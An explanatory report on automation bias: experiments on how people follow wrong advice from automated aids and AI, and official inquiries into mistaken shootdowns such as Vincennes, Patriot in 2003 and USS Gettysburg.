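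A longer run of correct answers did not make the error more common. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after 20, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the longest session had only four half-hour blocks, and pilots and control room staff may use a system for years. The experiment cannot show whether one failure during training would still protect them months later.

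### Why attention slips

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and most automation bias are both problems of attention. In their model, as Manzey and colleagues summarize it, these problems arise from a combination of the person, the situation and the automation. Manzey and colleagues also describe how they can develop over time. Each correct answer raises a person's trust in the aid, so the person puts less effort into checking. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does no harm, and the person learns that less effort is enough. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

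This explains how someone can look without taking anything in, because people can go through the routine of checking after they stop paying attention. It also fits the strong effect of one early failure. It fits less well with the finding that 20 correct answers were no more dangerous than 5, unless most of the drop in attention happens very early.

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found that automation bias also occurs when people do a single task, although researchers had mostly linked it to doing several at once. These single tasks were typically diagnostic rather than monitoring tasks, and verifying the aid's answer was complicated. A doctor with only one patient may still struggle to check a diagnosis if that means combining several test results. Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental load may matter more than the number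 of tasks, and that designers might reduce the bias by reducing that load.

The evidence that harder tasks make people check less is mixed. In the first life-support experiment, participants completed 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, and 91% when they also had to adjust the system to tell two faults apart. The people whose automated aid did the most work skipped the most steps. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which tested software that warns of prescribing errors, found that neither complex tasks nor interruptions made participants more likely to follow the software's mistakes. Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

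The link between less checking and more errors is better supported. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that people consulted drug references less when they had software that issued medication alerts. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more mistakes.

An aid can cause errors even when its user doesn't trust it. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. They studied radiologists who used software that marks possible cancers on breast X-rays. The software helped some radiologists with some cases but caused others to make more errors, and it could cause these errors even when the radiologists reported distrusting it.

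Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways this might happen. False marks take time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A radiologist may also become less cautious about borderline cases. Without the software, she might call a patient back because of a faint shadow, but with it she may wait to see whether the software marks the shadow too. Training her to trust the software less would not reduce the time she loses to false marks.

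### When is it reasonable not to check?

Relying on an aid may be sensible if it is usually right and checking it takes effort. Alberdi and colleagues cite the human-factors researchers Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argue that operators often know an aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save their attention for other work. In a systematic review of automation bias in healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most research finds better overall performance with decision aids. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid also outscored those without it.

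It is less clear that people use the saved effort well. Skitka's aided students were no better at the tracking task than the others, and found the work just as hard. But in the life-support experiment, the aids reduced workload, and people with the most automated aid immediately became better at remembering their second task of recording carbon dioxide levels every minute.

A simple calculation shows when skipping a check makes sense. Let q be the probability that the aid is right in this case, and d the probability that a check would expose a wrong answer. Let H be the harm of acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking, including any work the person neglects in the meantime. If the check never overturns a correct answer, it is worth making when

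(1 − q) × d × H > c

If the aid is right 95% of the time and a check catches 90% of its mistakes, checking is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong action is more than about 22 times the burden of the check. If the aid is right 99.9% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1,100 times. A busy clerk can reasonably accept a spelling correction without looking it up. A pilot deciding whether to shut down an engine has much more to lose, and reading five indicators is a small burden unless something else needs attention at once.

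The defense also applies to some cases where people check less. In the life-support experiment, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though they still opened nearly all the ones they needed. This saved effort with little or no loss of accuracy.

The defense does not cover people who open every reading but register none of them. They spend the effort of checking, but d falls to almost zero. It also does not cover people who follow the aid against evidence they know to be better. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were never wrong, so a contrary gauge reading reduced q to zero. The defense could excuse them only for not looking at the gauges, and looking took little effort because the gauges were on the same screen.

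Relying on a system because it is "usually right" can also mean ignoring base rates. The threat-detection system in the earlier example labels about 99% of all cases correctly, yet only 8.7% of its alerts are correct. When it raises no alert, it is wrong in only 50 of about 989,000 cases. An operator may therefore be reasonable to rely on the system when it raises no alert, but reckless to act on its alerts. The q in the formula has to be the accuracy of the kind of output the operator has received.

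Overall scores can also mislead because they count every error equally. Skitka's aided students scored five points higher than the students without an aid, but they would have done worse if following a wrong instruction had counted as more than about 2.3 times as bad as any other error.

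## Do people follow modern AI classifications in the same way?

People also follow wrong advice they believe comes from a modern AI system, but how often varies widely with the task and the person. In the experiments closest to a military decision, people label an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, receive advice, and can then change their answer.

### Friend or adversary?

The design comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, learned to recognize each side's aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person labeled ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden.

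In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could keep or change the label. The experimenters attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their label in 23% of the rounds with advice. This measures reliance on advice, not automation bias, because a change could correct a mistake or create one.

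Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because a little knowledge tends to make people overconfident. Their statistical model supports this. The chance of changing a label to follow an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The fall is less certain than the rise because few people were at the top of the 0-to-1 scale, and three quarters scored below about 0.31.

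People who rely less on advice don't necessarily use it better. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Among people who did badly in practice, those with little AI background were about as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one as from a wrong answer to a right one. In the same group, nearly 70% of switches by those with the most AI background corrected a wrong answer.

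### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who train to become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant labeled ten aircraft.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
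| Changed label, advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed label, advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed label, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed label, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues report higher overall switching rates in their summary tables, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, and do not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched less than civilians in both sets of figures.

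Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description was no guide to the accuracy of the advice, which the experimenters had randomized. A manufacturer's claims about a real system could mislead an officer in the same way.

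The last row of the table gives the best measure of automation bias. It covers only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. Both rates probably understate how often people gave up a right answer, because anyone whose first label already matched the wrong advice had nothing to change.

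Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cadets' training caused the gap. That training includes courses on AI and on decisions in combat, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all students at one American academy, where 45% of those invited took part in 2025. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap.

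Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high, because they seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the person had already chosen the right label. Keeping a right answer after the AI agrees with it is not rejecting advice. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, so there would have been about 1,580 easier rounds with advice, close to the paper's total of 1,592.

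People followed wrong advice less often in the aircraft experiment than in the older life-support experiment, but this doesn't show that they are warier of AI than of earlier automation. The life-support aid had built up a record of correct diagnoses before it failed, while the aircraft advisers had no track record. The aircraft task also made people choose a label before they saw any advice, whereas an operator whose radar screen already shows a label may never form a separate judgment.

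### Doctors with a faulty adviser

Training in AI did not protect physicians from automation bias in a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI*. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

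Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but serious errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

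Some of that loss may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Good advice presumably raised the first group's scores, and the trial had no group that worked without AI. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did compare wrong advice with a baseline. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below that baseline, while correct ones greatly improved it.

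To measure how often an AI's advice replaces a correct judgment, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. The AI may not have caused all of these reversals, since experts may change their estimates when they repeat a task weeks later.

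The experts worked through half of the images under time pressure. This did not make the reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because experts short of time moved further towards the AI's number. Researchers often measure such movement with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own.

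Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves accuracy, so giving advice equal weight is not in itself a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is arguably too little. The danger is giving a bad estimate the same weight as a good one. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fire, people can't settle on a value in between, so a moderate pull towards the AI may have no effect in most cases and reverse the decision in a few.

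### Experience and confidence

Experienced people resist wrong advice better, but they still follow it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
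|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. A hospital that evaluated its staff only on cases the AI got right could therefore miss a large difference in their ability to catch the AI's mistakes.

Confidence can reduce or increase reliance on AI, depending on where the confidence comes from. In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident while working alone relied less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. The aircraft survey had a similar result for confidence based on performance. People who got every practice round right changed their label on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

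An AI that agrees with people can also make them more confident without giving them any evidence. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues asked 81 people to choose a diagnosis for symptoms described in a short text, then played a spoken AI recommendation. The researchers had decided in advance whether the AI would agree, regardless of which diagnosis the participant chose. Participants still became more confident after it agreed with them.

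### When people discount the AI

When the AI disagreed with them in the same experiment, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score any diagnosis as correct, so we can't tell whether the participants who kept theirs were right to do so.

The aircraft survey shows more clearly who discounts AI. People with the least AI background switched less than those with a moderate amount. People with little trust in AI also paid less attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, so evidence that a system works may be less persuasive to them.

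People who did well in practice were also less likely to switch for an AI than for a well-tested human analyst. Those with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. For the well-tested analyst, the rate stayed at around 24% however well people had done in practice. But when the adviser was still in testing, Horowitz and Kahn found that participants overall switched more for the AI than for the human. They suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

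### Who seems able and responsible

AI advice usually differs from human advice in content as well as source, so a fair comparison requires identical advice with different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made this comparison in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human grader. The teachers could revise the score.

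When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair grade if they thought an AI had given the score. When it was too lenient, believing it came from an AI made no statistically significant difference. So the teachers didn't discount the AI overall, and they deferred to it when its score was too harsh.

The effect was small in absolute terms. Silicon Canals, a news site that examined the paper's tables, reports an average gap of 1.384 points for harsh human scores, so the AI label added about 0.3 points. The teachers also tended to raise marks regardless of the label.

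Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able and more responsible for the score. Teachers may take a strict mark as a sign of competence and a generous one as a sign of carelessness. If so, people might defer more to a classifier that labels a harmless aircraft hostile than to one that labels a hostile aircraft harmless, though nobody has shown that the pattern extends beyond grading. The explanation is less certain than the effect, because the teachers rated the AI after entering their own mark. Some may have judged the AI responsible in order to justify leaving its score alone.

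People's stated opinions of AI don't reliably predict whether they will defer to it. Dolan (2026) reports in PsyPost that the teachers said they distrusted AI but still accepted its harsh mistakes. Alberdi and colleagues had found much the same with radiologists. But in the largest experiment on reviewing AI suggestions, people with a low opinion of AI caught more errors.

### The effort of correcting a label

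That experiment also tested whether people accept more mistakes when correcting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, and marked each one correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

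Those who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though it did not differ in a model that adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people less likely to object, whether the figure was right or wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it, so that nobody can save effort by agreeing.

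Whether this trade is acceptable depends on which error does more harm. If people must write a justification to override a "hostile" label but can accept it with one click, the extra work favors the irreversible action. Requiring a justification for accepting the label instead would favor restraint.

Some mistakes were too hard for the participants to recognize. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75, or because participants lacked the knowledge they needed to find more errors.

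The skeptics' advantage may also depend on how often the AI was wrong. Beck and colleagues measured performance on seven figures, four of them wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, which lowers the score only slightly when most figures are wrong.

Suppose a skeptic accepts 30% of wrong figures and rejects 30% of right ones, while a more trusting person accepts 40% of wrong figures and rejects 20% of right ones. On the experiment's mix of right and wrong figures, the skeptic judges 70% of figures correctly and the trusting person about 69%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the skeptic still scores 70%, but the trusting person scores 79%. The skeptic is the better choice even then if accepting a wrong figure does enough more harm than rejecting a right one.

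### Frequent errors and low stakes

Most of these experiments used advisers that were wrong far more often than a system in service should be. The aircraft advice and the flawed recommendations in the physicians' trial were wrong about half the time. Researchers need many wrong answers to measure how people respond to them, but the resulting rates don't show how often mistakes would happen in practice. If an AI mislabels 1 aircraft in 100 and people follow 8.3% of its wrong labels, as the cadets did, about 8 aircraft in 10,000 would still have a wrong label after human review. The real figure could be higher, because people may check less once they have seen the AI get hundreds of cases right.

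Wrong answers in these studies also couldn't kill anyone. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of how well they did. Real danger could make people check more carefully, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. Real danger could also make people act sooner, since a crew that believes it is under attack has a strong reason to accept a "hostile" label.

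The participants also worked alone, without orders or a commander. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's procedures might call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants. Officers who followed them could act on wrong labels that they would have questioned as individuals.

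## What happened when armed forces fired on unconfirmed identifications?

Official inquiries into mistaken shootings show what evidence military crews had in real operations and how they used it. In some cases the machine's label was wrong, and in others the display was right but people misread it or never looked at it.

### What an IFF reply can show

Crews identify aircraft partly by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query to which friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code. Both airliners and military aircraft reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II and the encrypted Mode IV.

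A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy cannot easily fake one, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Suppose hostile aircraft never reply and 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply because of a fault or a wrong code. A hostile aircraft is then 50 times as likely to be silent as a friendly one. If there are 1,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, the odds that a silent aircraft is hostile are 50 to 1,000, a probability of less than 5%. Silence on a military mode does not help distinguish an airliner from an attacker, since neither would reply.

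### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, had recorded its data on tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with what the crew had reported.

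| | Reported by crew members | Recorded by the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet at launch and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| IFF | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s | Mode III only |
| Path | Turning off the air route to attack | Inside the air route, about 3.4 nautical miles from its center line |

Some 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began to report that the aircraft's altitude was falling, although his own console showed it rising. Investigators thought he might have confused altitude with range, or called out only the shrinking range, which others took for altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit.

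Three other crew members supported his report, but it is unclear whether they reached the same conclusion independently. Another sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which turned out to be that of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile struck.

The captain's chief adviser on air threats had a readout in front of him that showed the true altitude. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the readout, and testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had been reliable before. The large screens the captain used could not display altitude.

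The IFF mistake began when the operator selected the airliner's track, which set his equipment to receive replies from the area around the airfield. He had to move that area by hand, and it stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

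Several people had evidence against the F-14 label. The tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again after the Mode II report and received only Mode III. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. An operator had looked for the flight in the airline schedule, but it had left 27 minutes late. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, two crew members judged the aircraft to be an airliner. They said they told their watch officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also decided the aircraft was not a threat.

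None of this evidence was conclusive. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed commercial routes, so the second IFF challenge could weaken the F-14 identification but not prove the aircraft was an airliner.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that unlikely, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because the crew had already classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have treated it the same way unless it was proved harmless. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own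 data.

CSET writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe pointed out that the system could not identify aircraft types. It displayed an accurate altitude and IFF code, and the crew had to interpret them. The crew believed one another instead of the correct display, which is almost the reverse of automation bias, though the design of the IFF equipment and the screens contributed to the error.

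### Could unanswered warnings identify an attacker?

The Vincennes also tried to confirm the identification by radio. It sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international civilian one. UPI (1988) reported that, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the airliner's crew may not have been monitoring the civilian frequency. US investigators thought this probable, since the pilots were climbing after takeoff and had to talk to two air traffic control centers.

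A pilot who did hear the warnings might not have known they were for him. Most warnings described an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft by its course and speed. Only one, from the Sides, gave the airliner's transponder code. That warning came about 40 seconds before the airliner was hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*.

An attacker would not answer a warning, but neither would an airline pilot who did not hear it or did not realize it was meant for him. If 80% of airliners that were warned would fail to answer, silence multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.25. Nobody had the data to estimate the true figure. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

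Those numbers could also have given crews a false idea of the base rate. Nearly every aircraft they challenged was military, but at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control center in a single week that July.

Obeying a warning could be dangerous too. On June 8, a British Airways crew answered a challenge from USS Halyburton, turned as instructed, and nearly hit another airliner.

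The inquiry recommended warnings that included the aircraft's transponder code, an option to display altitude on the large screens, and IFF equipment that followed the selected track automatically. It also proposed exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans for psychological testing of Aegis operators and no disciplinary action. *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) records that the ICAO Council blamed the loss on "events and errors in identification" and urged governments to coordinate civil and military flights.

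### USS Stark and the price of holding fire

Fourteen months earlier, on May 17, 1987, the crew of another US ship in the Gulf, the frigate USS Stark, radioed an approaching Iraqi jet, received no answer, and did not fire. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and its aircraft often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. The jet launched two missiles, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The Navy's inquiry faulted the captain and his watch officers for failing to use the ship's defenses.

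The two crews had much the same evidence, an aircraft that kept approaching and did not reply, but the aircraft approaching the Stark was an attacker and Flight 655 was an airliner. A rule of firing on any aircraft that ignores warnings would have protected the Stark but still destroyed Flight 655.

After the Stark attack, commanders received revised rules of engagement that stressed they did not have to be shot at before responding. The captain of the Vincennes knew about the attack, and Fogarty listed it among the factors behind the captain's decision to fire.

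The threshold formula shows why the choice was so hard. Wrongly firing on the airliner killed 290 people, and 37 died when the Stark wrongly held fire. If only deaths count, a captain weighing those two outcomes should fire only if the chance of an attack is above 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89%. If an attack might kill 400 people aboard a cruiser, the threshold falls to 42%. This calculation leaves out a captain's special duty to the crew and the chance that an attacking missile would miss.

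The Vincennes's captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signal from it. More reports arrived while he waited, but the most important new one, that the aircraft was descending, was false.

### A second pilot's look

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and their pilots did not know the helicopters were there.

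The lead pilot tried IFF first. The helicopters were using the wrong code for that area because nobody had told their crews to change it. An encrypted Mode IV query also failed to give a lasting friendly reply, and investigators never fully explained why. An AWACS aircraft, which directs other aircraft using its own radar, had tracked the helicopters earlier, but its controllers did not warn the fighters that the contacts could be friendly.

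The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by sight. The leader flew past, called them Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered "tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft. The leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds. The wingman later told investigators that he had not positively identified them.

The wingman's look therefore did not independently confirm the identification. He had heard the leader's answer before forming his own, and his reply gave the number of helicopters, not their type. Even if he had clearly answered "yes, Hinds," both pilots could have made the same mistake for the same reasons. Both had little training in recognizing helicopters, expected no friendly ones, and saw them briefly from a fast jet. The Black Hawks also carried external fuel tanks that made them look more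 like Hinds.

A radio call to the helicopters or a query to the Army unit that had sent them would have used different information. The Air Force's investigation found failures throughout the operation, including poor coordination between Army and Air Force flights. The services changed their procedures and training afterwards.

### Patriot in 2003: two wrong labels

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, classifies them, and guides missiles to intercept them. It can either recommend a target for an operator to approve or fire automatically unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software twice mislabeled friendly aircraft, and Patriot missiles killed three airmen.

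On March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The operators queried its IFF (identification friend or foe) system, received no reply, and fired in self-defense, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

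The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered many weapons from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to use, so a descending Tornado could match them. The aircraft's IFF had probably failed, possibly without warning its crew.

The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a neighboring battery for contact with headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on general threats rather than false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

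The IFF query was a real check because it used different equipment from the classification software and a friendly reply could have stopped the shot. But it could not distinguish a missile from an aircraft with a broken transponder. The board recommended changing the classification criteria, the firing rules and the crews' training, and wanted Tornado crews to be warned of any IFF failure.

On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, later described how it happened. After the earlier mistakes, the batteries were keeping their launchers on standby. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so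 it fired as soon as they were ready.

Keeping the launchers on standby was meant to ensure that a person approved every launch. It failed because the officer who ordered them off standby did not realize that the order would also allow the system to fire.

### Why Patriot crews trusted the label

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that a chain of human and machine failures had led to the shootings. According to CSET, the board found Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software badly suited to the mission. The Army had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, in which a delay of seconds could be fatal, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and a huge number of friendly aircraft.

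The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very reliable classifier makes mistakes at that scale. If it wrongly labeled a friendly aircraft as a missile once in a million observations, it would make two such errors in two million. A label that implied an Iraqi air attack deserved particular doubt because Iraq's air force did not fly at all during the invasion, though the crew that fired on the Tornado on the fourth day of the war could not yet be sure of that.

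Hawley's explanation was that the Army had automated Patriot without preparing people to supervise it. Tests had revealed classification errors years before, but Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War made them easier to discount. Crews practiced fixed drills and learned to respond quickly. Hawley argued that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than this training provided, because the operator has to recognize the unusual case in which the system is wrong.

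CSET reports similar criticism of the Army's "rote drills". Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, but in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. One researcher quoted by CSET argues that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in practice fully automatic.

CSET calls this automation bias, but the Tornado case fits the definition only partly, because the operators had little contrary evidence available. The IFF query seemed to support the label, their communications were poor, and nobody had trained them to recognize a false alarm. The Army had created most of those conditions before the aircraft appeared on the screen.

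### Would the Navy's approach have been safer?

Aegis can perform much the same functions as Patriot, from manual identification to automatic firing. According to CSET, the Army favored automatic operation for Patriot, while the Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify each track on Aegis and warned them that equipment could fail.

A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by CSET told sailors that their IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, and advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy, even though they had not checked whether faulty equipment explained the missing reply.

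The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because the Vincennes and Patriot shootings happened 15 years apart, in different kinds of war, and are too few to compare error rates. Giving people more control reduces the danger of a wrong automated label, but it also gives them more chances to replace a correct reading with a wrong one, as the Vincennes's crew did.

### Flight 752 and the missing answer

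Iranian air defenses shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its forces expected retaliation.

Iran's aviation investigators traced the mistake to a mobile missile unit whose crew had not correctly realigned its radar with north after changing position. This left an error of more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared on the display as a target approaching Tehran from the southwest. Looking at the display again would not have revealed the mistake, because every bearing on it was wrong.

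The unit's rules required a separate check: the operator had to report the target and wait for permission, and he was not allowed to fire if no answer came. According to the Iranian report, his message never reached the command center, and he fired without permission. Commanders could have compared the target with civilian flight information, which did not depend on the unit's radar. Several other airliners had already taken off safely that morning.

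The rule set the right default, but nothing physically prevented the operator from breaking it. This account comes from Iran, which was investigating its own forces. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, objected that Iran's report did not explain why the failures occurred. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was planned, but blamed Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open and for how they ran their air defenses.

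### USS Gettysburg: when silence meant a broken system

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected before a missile hit their jet. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

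The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, as had Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. A new shift had just taken over, and its operators did not know that the IFF was faulty (The Washington Times, 2025). They saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, although investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly.

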